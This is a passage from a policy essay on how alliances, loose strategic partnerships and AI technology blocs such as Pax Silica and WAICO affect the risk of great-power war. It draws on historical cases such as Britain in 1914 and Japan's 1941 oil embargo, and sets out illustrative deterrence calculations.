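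An alliance network is stable if no country is vulnerable to a successful attack, no two countries could make such an attack possible by forming a new alliance, and dropping any existing alliance would leave both its members vulnerable. The last condition is included because maintaining an alliance takes resources, and countries will not maintain one that brings them no benefit.

Jackson and Nei show that alliances formed for purely military reasons can't meet all three conditions. Three countries of equal strength illustrate the problem, with γ set at 1.5:

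- With no alliances, nobody can attack successfully, but any two countries could ally and defeat the third, because 2 is greater than 1.5.
- With one alliance, its two members can already defeat the outsider.
- If the outsider allies with one of them, that partner can still join the other in attacking it.
- If all three are allied, any two can turn on the third.

If γ were 2 or more, no attack would succeed and no alliance would be worth maintaining, so the stable outcome would be a world without alliances. Jackson and Nei think the same could happen if every country had nuclear weapons.

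Trade can make some alliance networks stable. Countries that trade with their allies have an economic reason to keep more alliances than their defence requires, and these extra alliances deter attacks. Countries also lose trade if they attack a trading partner.

The historical pattern fits, as wars became rarer when alliances became more numerous and durable. Counting agreements that promise only consultation, a country had 2.5 alliances on average from 1816 to 1950, and an alliance had a 70 per cent chance of still existing five years later. From 1951 to 2003 the average was 10.5 alliances, and the chance was 95 per cent. Wars per pair of countries fell by more than nine-tenths between 1820–1959 and 1960–2000. That comparison exaggerates the change, because the number of countries rose from 75 in 1950 to 192 in 2003, which created thousands of pairs of distant states with little to fight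 about. Wars per country fell by two-thirds, and militarized disputes per pair fell by half.

It is hard to tell how much of this peace came from trade. World exports were 11.7 per cent of output in 1973, but they had been 11.9 per cent in 1913, the year before the First World War began. Jackson and Nei acknowledge that incomes, democracy and military technology also changed over the period. Still, their model gives a reason to worry about loosening alliances in general, whichever pacts are involved. When countries have few alliances and change them often, each new alignment can leave some country exposed.

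### Two nuclear-armed leading powers

Most of these results come from ordinary pairs of states. Very few pairs of leading powers have both had nuclear weapons, and the Cold War is the main example of two such powers leading rival alliances. Defense Priorities (2025), a think tank that wants the United States to give up some of its commitments, attributes the absence of direct war between great powers since 1945 largely to nuclear weapons. If so, the Cold War is weak evidence that defence pacts prevented war.

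Defense Priorities also argues that a nuclear power's promise to an ally is hard to believe, because keeping it could mean annihilation. In the earlier example, the ally fought because it would have lost 15 by breaking its promise. If fighting could lead to a nuclear war in which it lost 1,000, a penalty of 15 would make no difference.

But the attacker would face the same danger. If the ally's intervention meant an additional loss of 1,000 for the attacker, attacking would be worth 30 − 1,040q, and a 3 per cent chance of intervention would be enough to deter it. Nuclear weapons make the ally's promise less believable, but they also mean that a smaller chance of intervention is enough to deter an attack. Hwang cites research that found alliances with nuclear-armed states help to prevent conflict. A rival might still try something too small to provoke a nuclear response, such as a blockade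 or the seizure of an island.

The studies also mostly count disputes or attacks between any two states, which is a different risk from war between the leading powers. For the rising and dominant powers to fight over an ally, the rising power must attack the ally and the dominant power must then intervene. A pact is supposed to make the attack less likely, but it does so by making intervention more likely. The next table illustrates this with invented figures for one year.

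| Dominant power's promise | Chance of attack on the ally | Chance that the dominant power then fights | Chance of war between the leading powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 1% | 95% | 0.95% |
| Vague | 4% | 50% | 2% |
| None | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |

Here, weakening a firm promise to defend an ally doubles the risk of war between the leading powers. Ending the promise instead cuts that risk by almost half but makes an attack on the ally ten times as likely. If the firm promise kept the chance of attack to 0.4 per cent, it would be the safest of the three options for everyone.

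A firm promise makes war between the leading powers less likely only if it deters attack very strongly. With Benson's average reduction of 18 per cent, it would lower the chance of attack only from 10 to 8.2 per cent, while the chance of war between the leading powers would rise from 0.5 to 7.8 per cent. That average may be far too low for a minor power under a nuclear-armed protector, since Benson found the clearest protection from violence among minor powers with major-power allies. Whether a pact makes war between the leading powers less likely depends on how much stronger deterrence is in such cases, which can't be determined from the average across ordinary pairs of states.

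## Partnerships without a promise to fight

A vague promise of help can create more risk than a firm promise or no promise, and many of the security ties states have formed since the Cold War contain no clear promise. China has only one mutual defence treaty, with North Korea. Yet by the end of the 2010s the United States and China together had more than 130 strategic partnerships, as Michalski found in *Diplomacy in a Changing World Order* (2019). China had more than 70 of them.

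### What partnerships contain

Governments usually announce a partnership in a joint declaration or memorandum that is not legally binding. They agree to meet regularly and to cooperate on subjects such as trade, investment and defence. Some partners name a common enemy without promising to fight it. The charter that the United States and Ukraine signed in 2021, which Rosendorf cites, described Russia as a threat and listed ways to counter it. Russia invaded Ukraine the following February, and the United States sent weapons but did not join the fighting.

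Partnership labels are a poor guide to how close two countries are. Xiang, in *What “Partnerships” Does China Have?*, lists more than 20 types of Chinese partnership, from a "friendly partnership" with Jamaica to "all-weather" partnerships with Pakistan, Belarus and Venezuela, and notes that China has no strict criteria for choosing between them. China has partnerships with both Russia and Ukraine, and with both Iran and Israel. In 2019 the United States had no formal strategic partnership with Japan or South Korea, although it had promised to defend them.

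Rosendorf searched government websites and found 381 partnerships involving at least one G20 country by 2020, about twice the number of alliances. Michalski put the world total at just over 150, so the count depends heavily on the definition. Rosendorf treated two states as having a common enemy if both had recently been in a militarized dispute with the same third state. In 2014, 21 per cent of such pairs had a partnership, compared with 6 per cent of other pairs. Partnerships were most likely between states with a common enemy but no alliance, which suggests that governments mainly use them as a substitute for alliances.

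Defence cooperation agreements have more practical content. These formal treaties cover matters such as joint exercises, officer training, weapons production and research, but include no promise of defence. *The Defense Cooperation Agreement Dataset (DCAD)* (Kinne, 2020) counts nearly 2,000 of them from 1980 to 2010, mostly between states that had no alliance. *Strategic partnerships in alliance politics* (Chang-Liao, Fu and Lin, 2025) finds that the United States increased trade and arms transfers more with non-allied partners than with allied ones. The United States can therefore help a country become much stronger, and better able to fight alongside American forces, without promising to defend it.

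### Guessing whether a partner will fight

Suppose a state is considering attacking a neighbor that has a partner. If it stays at peace, it keeps 0.4 of a disputed prize. If it attacks, it wins the whole prize with probability 0.7 when the neighbor fights alone and 0.4 when the partner joins in. Fighting reduces its payoff by 0.2 either way. If it thinks the partner will join with probability q, attacking is worth 0.7 − 0.3q − 0.2, or 0.5 − 0.3q. This is more than 0.4 only if q is below 1/3.

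The attacker decides on the basis of its own estimate, but the true chance determines whether the war spreads.

| Attacker's estimate | True chance that the partner joins | Attack? | Chance of a wider war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | Yes | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Yes | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | No | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | No | 0 |

A loose tie is most dangerous when the attacker puts the chance that the partner will fight below 1/3 and the true chance is well above that. An attacker that estimates the chance at 0.2 expects the war to be worth 0.44. If the true chance is 0.8, the war is worth only 0.26, and the attacker would have stayed at peace if it had known. The opposite mistake prevents a war, because the attacker holds back for fear of a partner that would probably have stayed out. A public treaty makes both mistakes less likely, and joint training can partly substitute for a treaty by making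 the partner's help more effective.

### Strength, provocation and entrapment

Loose ties make the strength of a bloc uncertain. In the earlier example of two blocs, a dominant power with a strength of 100 and allies worth 80 faced a challenger's bloc worth 80. If each of those allies became a partner with an even chance of joining a war, the dominant power's bloc would be worth 140 on average, and the ratio between the blocs would be 0.57. But the partners might well all make the same choice, in which case the ratio would be 0.44 if they joined and 0.80, the usual threshold for parity, if they stayed out. Kim's theory does not specify which ratio governments would act on, and Kim's data cannot show which, because an index based on formal treaties misses most partnerships.

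A new partnership should provoke a rival less than a new alliance would. In the example for Benson and Smith's model, a dependable ally lowered the rival's payoff from war from 0.4 to 0.2, and war became possible once the alliance had more than a one-in-three chance per period of taking effect. A partner with an even chance of helping would lower the payoff only to 0.3, which would double that threshold to two-thirds. If the chance of help were 30 per cent, war would not become possible however quickly the partnership took effect. This holds only if the rival believes that the partnership will stay loose. If it expects a defence pact to follow, it has the same reason to attack early as it would against an alliance that is still forming.

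A state that has made no promise can stay out of a partner's war without breaking its word, and a partner that knows this has less reason to be reckless. This makes entrapment less likely but abandonment more likely. The state may still decide to fight if its partner's defeat would endanger its own security, as Britain did in 1914.

### Britain, Germany and the naval race

Before the First World War, Britain had agreements with France and Russia that did not oblige it to fight. The Entente Cordiale of 1904 settled colonial disputes with France, chiefly over Egypt and Morocco. A 1907 agreement with Russia did the same for Persia, Afghanistan and Tibet. France and Russia were both old rivals of Britain. Lynch, in *Historical Insights Into Great Power Competition*, uses the three countries' alignment against Germany as an example of great powers responding more to shared threats than to shared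 ideology.

Britain was also in a naval race with Germany, which had been building a large battle fleet since 1898. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who led the program, wanted a fleet strong enough that defeating it would leave Britain with too few ships to be safe from France and Russia. This fleet did not need to match the Royal Navy ship for ship. The ententes undermined his plan because France and Russia were no longer likely to take advantage of a weakened Britain.

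Britain improved its position in the naval technology race against Germany with help from partners it had not promised to defend. In 1906 it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made all earlier ones obsolete, including Britain's own. This gave Germany a chance to catch up, but Britain built more of the new ships. It also brought battleships home from the Mediterranean while France concentrated its fleet there. By 1913 Germany was giving priority to its army.

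These arrangements also made it harder for Britain to stay out of a war. The French navy now gave France's northern coast little protection, and British and French officers had been planning since 1906 to send British troops to France. In November 1912 the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, and the French ambassador exchanged letters confirming that the military talks did not commit either government to fight. But on 2 August 1914, before Germany invaded Belgium, the British cabinet agreed to protect the French coast from the German fleet.

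In 1912 Germany offered to slow its shipbuilding if Britain promised to stay neutral in a European war, and Britain refused. In July 1914 Grey again refused to promise neutrality. He also refused to give France and Russia any guarantee beyond the ententes, as Benson recounts in *Constructing International Security*. Many historians have blamed this policy for misleading both sides, since Germany could hope Britain would stay out while France and Russia could hope it would fight.

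The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, still hoped for British neutrality on 29 July, when Grey warned the German ambassador that Britain might not stand aside if France became involved. That night Bethmann urged Austria-Hungary to accept mediation, which suggests that an earlier warning might have changed German policy. But Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August despite the warning. Britain entered the war on 4 August, after German troops crossed into Belgium.

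A firm British promise might have made little difference to the German generals, who largely expected Britain to fight but thought its army too small to matter in a short war. If a partner's help lowered the attacker's chance of winning only from 0.7 to 0.65, attacking would be worth at least 0.45, and even certain intervention would not deter the attacker. Grey also could not make such a promise, because much of the cabinet opposed fighting for France until the threat to Belgium became clear. Germany may have misjudged how likely Britain was to fight, but the cabinet's division kept the British government from estimating this well either.

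### Deliberate ambiguity

Grey also worried that a guarantee would encourage France and Russia to take risks. This problem is known as moral hazard, in which someone protected from the consequences of a risk becomes more willing to take it, and Benson builds a theory on it. A government that wants to deter an enemy without emboldening its ally may deliberately leave unclear whether it will fight. Benson classes 259 alliances from 1816 to 2000 as designed to deter threats to their members. Of these, 74 promised help in any event, 139 promised it only if an outsider started the conflict, and 46 left the decision open.

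Benson's main example is the 1954 American treaty with Taiwan. It did not name Quemoy and the other small islands off the Chinese coast, but the two governments could agree to add territories later. China therefore could not be sure that the United States would stay out of a fight over the islands. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called the policy "deterrence by uncertainty". A promise to help only if China attacked first would have been hard to apply, because skirmishes around the islands were frequent and outsiders could not easily tell who had started them. Chiang Kai-shek could have used a firm guarantee to draw the United States into a war with China.

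The earlier numbers can illustrate how ambiguity might work. The attacker holds back if it puts the chance of intervention above 1/3. Suppose the protected state is considering a provocation that would gain it 0.1 if its protector joined in and lose it 0.2 if the protector stayed out. It will go ahead only if it puts the chance above 2/3. If both states put the chance at 1/2, neither starts a war, whereas the protected state would be tempted if intervention were certain, and the attacker would be tempted if it were ruled out.

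This works only if the two sides make similar estimates. If the attacker puts the chance at 0.25 and the ally puts it at 0.75, both will be ready to fight. The ally must also have enough to lose. If it would lose only 0.04 from a failed provocation, it would take the risk at any chance above 0.29, and no single probability would restrain both sides.

The deterrence theorist Thomas Schelling thought that ambiguity over Quemoy weakened the American threat because China could see the loophole. In Fearon's later work on signals of commitment, a half-hearted promise similarly fails because the challenger takes it as evidence that the protector will not fight. Benson replies that these arguments leave out the ally's behavior, and that a challenger need not read vague wording as weakness if it knows the protector is trying to restrain its ally. But Benson's own statistical work found no fall in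 violent attacks on states whose allies had left themselves a way out of fighting, so the evidence that ambiguity restrains attackers is weaker than the theoretical case for it.

### China and the war on Iran

China promised to invest $400 billion in Iran in a 25-year agreement signed in 2021, according to The Irish Times' *China signals support for Iran while keeping its distance* (2026), and Chinese, Russian and Iranian forces held joint exercises off the Iranian coast in February 2026. But the agreement had no mutual defence clause, as IANS's *China's stance during West Asia conflict showcases Iran as its second-tier partner* (2026) points out. China also kept a low profile during the twelve-day war of June 2025. Weitz's *Explaining China’s Reactive Response to the Iran War* attributes this partly to China's competing ties in the region.

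As American forces gathered in the Gulf in early 2026, China encouraged diplomacy but avoided strong support for Iran, according to Chatham House's *China is playing the long game over Iran* (2026). When the United States and Israel attacked, China waited several hours before calling for the fighting to stop. Global News' *China’s reaction to U.S. attack on Iran ‘restrained,’ say experts* (2026) reports that China's foreign minister condemned the strikes the next day. China sent no forces, though PISM, a Polish research institute, mentions unofficial reports that it shared satellite images and supplied small amounts of chemicals for rocket fuel.

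Wan attributes China's calm partly to its view that losing a partner does not threaten its own survival. Staying out of the war still had drawbacks for China. *What the Iran War Reveals About the Limits of Chinese Power* (Fair Observer, 2026) reports that Iran supplied about 13 per cent of the crude oil that China imported by sea in 2025, and argues that other governments will now be more hesitant to rely on China for their security.

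A defence pact with Iran would have forced China to choose between fighting the United States and breaking its word. The partnership spared China that choice but did not prevent the attack on Iran. The attackers had good reason to think that China would stay out, and it did. German leaders in 1914 hoped that Britain would stay out, but it entered the war. Britain's tie to France was about as loose as China's tie to Iran, but China's decision was easier to predict because it had already stayed out of the fighting in June 2025.

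China's restraint over Iran could mislead a state considering an attack on another Chinese partner. NDTV's *China Will Back Pakistan But Leave Iran Exposed In War* quotes Howard Zhang, a trustee of UK China Transparency, who places Russia and Pakistan well above Iran in a hierarchy of partners. China has no mutual defence treaty with Russia or Pakistan, so an attacker would have to guess how far China would go to help them. China's official labels for its partners would not help much. Venezuela was one of its three "all-weather" partners, yet The Irish Times names it alongside Iran as a country that has learned the difference between a partner and an ally.

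### Smaller states that hedge

Many smaller states hedge because they do not want to choose between the leading powers. They keep useful ties with both sides but avoid commitments that would force them to join a war. According to Kinne, Mongolia signed nearly three dozen defence cooperation agreements after it lost Soviet support in the early 1990s, which gave it access to training, weapons and research from many countries. When Indonesia signed an agreement with China in 2007, its defence minister insisted that Indonesia did not intend to sign a defence treaty.

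A state's room to hedge depends on its existing ties and disputes. Jung, a political scientist, predicts that Asian states will respond differently to the shift in power between the United States and China depending on whether they have an American alliance and whether they have a territorial conflict with China. Their strategies range from arming and seeking allies against China to "hesitant bandwagoning", or moving cautiously toward China.

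Hedging lets a small state avoid entrapment, and it may restrain the leading powers, since either could drive the state toward its rival by pressing too hard. But it also makes the balance between the blocs harder to judge. In the earlier example, one ally's choice of side could nearly double the ratio between the blocs. If such a state hedges, each leading power may expect to win it over, and both could then be too confident to accept any peaceful division of what they dispute. A hedging state that hosts data centres for one or both powers adds to the uncertainty.

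### Looser ties on both sides

Wan argues that looser ties on both sides make war between the United States and China less likely, if nothing else changes. In Wan's view, rivalry between great powers turns into war mainly through their alliances, and both countries are moving away from binding commitments. China is wary of alliances partly because it felt betrayed by the Soviet Union and North Vietnam. The Trump administration is weakening American alliances for domestic and ideological reasons. Both countries are large enough to rely on their own resources, and both have nuclear weapons, so Wan thinks they can stay out of other states' quarrels in a way that Athens and Sparta could not.

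Kim's version of power transition theory gives a reason for doubt. The United States has defence pacts with dozens of countries and China has one, so loosening ties on both sides would bring the blocs closer to parity. Wan's answer depends on Waltz's claim that allies matter little to a superpower. Wan adds that new military technology may make American forces less dependent on allies. This answer is much weaker if Onea is right that even a superpower may badly need some of its allies.

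It is also unclear whether China would stay uncommitted if American alliances weakened. Wan notes that China has not rushed to form defence pacts where the United States is absent, and takes this as evidence that China fears entrapment. Jung sees China as a "lonely" rising power whose location, authoritarian government and fast growth make other Asian states wary of it. If China has few allies mainly because few states want to join it, a weaker American presence could help it gain some. Chatham House's *China and Russia's strategic duo endures* (2026) offers some support for Wan, finding that shared interests have sustained China's relationship with Russia without treaty obligations or deep trust.

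The other objection is that looser ties deter less. Lynch argues that a great power's alliances with smaller states deter best when the allies have compatible equipment, similar military doctrines and a joint command, which few partnerships provide. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay argue in *Inducing Deterrence Through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts* that emboldening an ally can itself prevent war. Suppose a challenger gains 0.3 if its target gives in to a threat and loses 0.1 if the target resists. If the target resists half the time, a threat is worth 0.10 on average to the challenger. If an ally's backing raises that to 80 per cent of the time, a threat is worth −0.02, and the challenger has no reason to make one. Wan also accepts Cha's account of how the United States used its East Asian alliances to restrain allies, and looser ties would weaken that control.

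Even if Wan is right that two powers with few commitments would be safer, reducing those commitments could be dangerous. A treaty can stay in force for years while doubts about it grow. Meanwhile, a rival may conclude that the dominant power will no longer fight for an ally, although that power's leaders, its troops in the country and its concern for its reputation still make intervention likely. In the earlier example, the rival puts the chance of intervention at 0.2 when it is actually 0.8.

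## Blocs built around chips and AI models

The states in a technology bloc share access to a technology and its supply chain and restrict outsiders' access. The United States has been building one around AI since December 2025, and China founded an AI organization in July 2026. Neither is a military alliance, since the members have not promised to fight for each other. Such blocs affect the risk of war mainly by excluding outsiders. Keeping chips from a rival may slow its rise but may also convince it to fight before the shortage weakens it.

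### Pax Silica

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026, including the European Union, for which the European Commission signed in June. The declaration accompanies Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). In it, the members say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, from minerals and energy to chips and leading models. They also support cooperation in enforcing their "respective policies" on sensitive technologies, so each government keeps its own export rules.

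On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. They agreed to set up working groups and to protect technologies that would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, along with the ports, networks and power systems behind AI supply chains. They did not name China, set penalties or promise to defend one another. Of the nine partners, only Australia, Japan, South Korea and Britain have defence pacts with the United States. The others are India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

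Pax Silica's membership is not always clear. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. In June, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed the Philippines as a member but not Taiwan. But in November the Philippines still had not signed its framework agreement, according to *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026). Bean notes that critics call the initiative unfocused and object that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

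According to The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies*, the State Department has said that Pax Silica is "not about isolating others". Some observers see it as a club whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). For now, the main restrictions come from American law. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It later persuaded Japan and the Netherlands, which produce some of those machines, to restrict their export too. These controls are older than Pax Silica and do not depend on it.

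### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Its stated aim is to promote international cooperation on AI and its global governance, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The founders included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela. Iran and Vietnam signed two weeks later. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

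The organization's main functions are to harmonize technical standards, make AI systems compatible and support open-source AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, a group of post-Soviet communications authorities. Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту* reports that the organization's AI work is for civil purposes only. Joining therefore gives Russia and Iran no claim to Chinese military help.

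| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Founding text | Non-binding declaration | Treaty that members ratify |
| Members | 25 (August 2026) | 38 (November 2026) |
| What members agree to do | Cooperate on supply chains, investment and protecting sensitive technology | Cooperate on standards, skills and open-source AI |
| Promise to fight | None | None |
| What outsiders lose | "Trusted partner" access | A say in the organization's work |
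| Leading power's own controls | Advanced chips and chipmaking machines | Critical minerals and, in draft, 23 AI technologies |

WAICO has the firmer legal basis, but its members do not commit to withholding anything from outsiders, so it is barely a technology bloc in the sense used here. Outside WAICO, China has used its near-monopoly over several critical minerals to retaliate against American tariffs, and on 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters.

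AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers installing restricted models abroad but not using them through websites or apps. It exempts technology that is already public, and China's commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. The distinction between installing a model and using it online matters to China's partners because a government with its own copy can keep using it after a quarrel with Beijing, while China could end online access at any time.

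### Pressure to choose

The United States wants governments to pick one grouping. The Indian Express' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, a Reuters story, describes a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 signatories of a looser American statement on AI. The letter warns that signing the Pax Silica Declaration is incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish when or in what form the department would send it. The department has since made a similar point in public, saying in The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* that countries cannot be trusted partners while "substantively engaging" in initiatives that advance a competing vision. The word "substantively" leaves room for nominal membership of WAICO.

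China's embassy in Washington replied to the Reuters story that politicizing trade and technology would "only stifle global AI advances".

Kazakhstan joined the American-led Pax Silica and the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) within three weeks. In RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, Assel Bitabar calls it the only country so far to have joined both, although Profit.kz's *Казахстан стал одним из учредителей Всемирной организации по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026) lists Qatar, another Pax Silica member, among WAICO's founders. Both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers use Nvidia chips, and the first opened late because the government had to wait for an American export licence. A planned group of data centres would need 100,000 more chips. Losing access to these licences would hurt Kazakhstan far more than expulsion from Pax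 Silica, but the United States wants Kazakh minerals and so also has reason to avoid a break. This gives Kazakhstan some of the influence that Woosang Kim expects of a pivotal middle power.

Other governments are trying to keep both options open. Indonesia has joined WAICO but wants access to American technology, and Singapore, one of the first members of Pax Silica, is considering joining WAICO. Saudi Arabia has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips, while its AI company Humain has built a platform on a Chinese model.

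A state's choice of technology bloc is a poor predictor of what it would do in a war. Kazakhstan belongs to the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led alliance with a mutual defence clause, yet it has joined the American technology bloc. Forcing a country like Kazakhstan to leave WAICO would add little to American military strength, but it could reduce China's access to minerals, markets and data centres, and make Chinese leaders expect further losses.

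### Fighting before supplies run out

Dale Copeland's trade expectations theory explains why those expectations could matter. Liberal theorists generally hold that trade makes war less likely because fighting would interrupt it, while many realists hold that a state that depends on imports is vulnerable and may fight to secure them. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (1996), Copeland argued that either effect can dominate, depending on what the state expects. A dependent state has a strong reason to keep the peace if it expects trade to continue, but if it expects its suppliers to cut it off, it has a reason to fight while it still can.

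Suppose peace is worth 10 to a state if it can trade and 6 if it can't, and war now is worth 7.5 after subtracting its losses. If the chance that trade will continue is e, peace is worth 6 + 4e on average, so the state prefers war when e is below 0.375. When e is 0.8, peace is worth 9.2 and the state prefers peace. When e is 0.2, peace is worth only 6.8 and the state prefers war, although the volume of trade today may be the same in both cases.

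The danger also depends on how well the state could manage without trade.

| Ability to replace the imports | Value of peace without trade | War is better if the chance of continued trade is below |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 6 | 0.38 |
| Moderate | 7 | 0.17 |
| Good | 8 | Never |

Expected losses from trade do not by themselves explain why the two sides cannot reach a deal, since the supplier could keep selling in return for concessions. A commitment problem could prevent such a deal, because neither side can guarantee that the supplier will keep selling next year or that the customer will not turn the goods into military strength. The fear that the customer will do so is a large part of the American argument for chip controls.

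In a 2015 book with the same main title, Copeland applied the theory to great-power conflicts from 1790 to 1991. Expectations are hard to study because researchers have to reconstruct them from what leaders wrote and said, and a leader who already wants war may exaggerate the threat of an embargo to win over colleagues.

### Japan and the oil embargo of 1941

Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. It had been fighting in China since 1937, and Washington responded by restricting exports, first of aviation fuel and then, in the autumn of 1940, of scrap iron. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, and officials then declined to release money for oil. Britain and the Dutch government in exile also imposed restrictions, which closed off the other main sources.

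At the end of July, Admiral Nagano Osami, the chief of the naval staff, told the emperor that Japan's oil would last two years, or 18 months if it went to war. Each month of negotiation used up fuel that the navy would need for fighting. In September the government set a deadline of early October for diplomacy, and later extended it to the end of November. On 7 December, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. It also invaded Southeast Asia, where its main economic target was the oil of the Dutch East Indies.

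This sequence fits Copeland's theory closely, but Japan had another reason besides the embargo not to delay. The US Congress had approved an enormous naval program in 1940. Japanese planners calculated that their fleet, about 70 per cent as strong as the American one in late 1941, would fall to 50 per cent by 1943 and 30 per cent by 1944. Even with plenty of oil, Japan would have had a motive for preventive war.

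Japan might also have recovered its trade by giving up some of its conquests. In November the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, asked it to withdraw from China and Indochina, but its leaders found this intolerable. Scott Sagan's *The Origins of the Pacific War* (1988) describes a long debate in Tokyo between two repugnant alternatives, not a rush into war. There would probably have been no oil embargo if Japan had not invaded China, and the embargo explains the timing of the attack better than it explains Japan's aims.

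In *Threshold of War* (1988), Waldo Heinrichs argued that Roosevelt hardened his policy toward Japan partly to keep it from attacking the Soviet Union while the Soviets were struggling to survive the German invasion. The United States had no defence pact with the Soviet Union, but a Soviet defeat would have freed Germany to concentrate on Britain.

The United States had also made no public promise to defend the Dutch East Indies or Britain's Asian colonies, and some historians doubt that Congress would have declared war over them. The Japanese navy assumed that the United States would fight anyway, so it decided to strike the American fleet first. In the earlier example of a loose partnership, an attacker that expected the partner to join in stayed at peace. Japan had the same expectation but thought peace would be even worse than a war that included the United States. Its expectation helped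 bring the United States into the war.

### How chips differ from oil

An army stops moving when it runs out of oil, but AI chips keep working for years after delivery, so a complete cut-off would leave China with all the compute it already had. However, if China added nothing while compute elsewhere kept growing 3.3-fold a year, its share of global compute would fall from about 10 per cent to 3 per cent after one year and 1 per cent after two. Leaders who thought that compute would decide the balance of power might find that decline as alarming as Nagano found the fuel figures.

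China can make some of its own chips, whereas Japan could not produce its own oil, and its synthetic fuel program fell far short of its targets. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, argued in an opinion article that American restrictions strengthen China's chip industry by creating demand for it. The restrictions do create demand, but Huawei's output is still tiny beside Nvidia's, so Chinese companies also rely on rented compute and smuggled chips. Most of China's economy and armed forces can nevertheless function without the newest AI chips, so staying at peace without them is much less bleak for China than staying at peace without oil was for Japan.

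An export control that tightens slowly, like an alliance that forms slowly, gives its target more time to prepare. As Dutch controls tightened, Chinese companies bought so many chipmaking machines that China accounted for nearly half of machine sales in early 2024 at ASML, the leading Dutch manufacturer. The target may use the extra time to stockpile and build factories, which makes it less dependent on foreign suppliers and gives it less reason to attack.

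The United States has also alternated between tightening and loosening its export controls. The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December it said it would permit sales of the more powerful H200. By late 2026 it was tightening controls again. Because of these reversals, Chinese leaders have some reason to think that a ban may not last, but they cannot rely on American supplies. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell. A state that doubts its supplier can reduce its dependence instead of going to war, though it has to accept a period of weakness.

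Nuclear weapons are probably the most important difference. In the earlier example, war was worth 7.5. If the risk of nuclear retaliation lowered its value to 5, even a certain and permanent end to trade would not make war worthwhile, because peace without trade is worth 6. Cyberattacks, sabotage and blockades may look less dangerous than open war, so they are more plausible responses to an embargo. They could still start a war if the other side retaliated more strongly than expected.

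China can also retaliate economically, since the chip industry and many others need its minerals. Japan had no comparable leverage over the United States in 1941. A total cut-off would hurt both sides, but this mutual dependence also gives each a reason to find new suppliers. If the United States succeeds first, Chinese leaders may expect harsher controls.

### The case for slowing a rising power

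In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. Organski's and Powell's theories both imply that keeping a large lead could help keep the peace, because it delays parity and makes the shift in power smaller.

Powell's rule can also show how controls might go too far. Its threshold is 0.25 when war destroys a fifth of the prize. Suppose the rising power's chance of winning is now 0.4.

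| Controls | Rising power's later chance of winning | Which power gains by attacking now? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | Dominant power |
| Moderate | 0.6 | Neither |
| Severe | 0.1 | Rising power |

Moderate controls prevent war in this example because they leave both powers with an acceptable future. Severe controls turn the rising power into a declining one, giving it the motive for preventive war that the dominant power had before. The figures are invented, and no government can measure the effect of chip controls on its chances in a war this precisely. Officials in Washington might choose controls that they consider moderate but officials in Beijing consider severe. Even moderate controls may increase the rising power's dissatisfaction.

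The Cold War offers some support for denying technology to a rival. From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated export controls on communist countries through a committee known as CoCom, which had no founding treaty. They withheld weapons, advanced machine tools and powerful computers. Companies sometimes broke the controls, as in the early 1980s, when the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and a Norwegian partner illegally sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. But the Soviet Union faced the restrictions for four decades without going to war over them.

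The Soviet Union depended less on foreign suppliers than Japan did, because it had vast reserves of oil and minerals and a large weapons industry. It also had nuclear weapons for almost the whole period. In these respects, modern China is more like the Soviet Union than like Japan in 1941. But China trades much more with the West than the Soviet Union did, so it has more to lose if restrictions spread from chips to ordinary commerce. Soviet leaders also did not generally believe that a single technology withheld from them would soon settle the rivalry for good, which some people now believe about AI.

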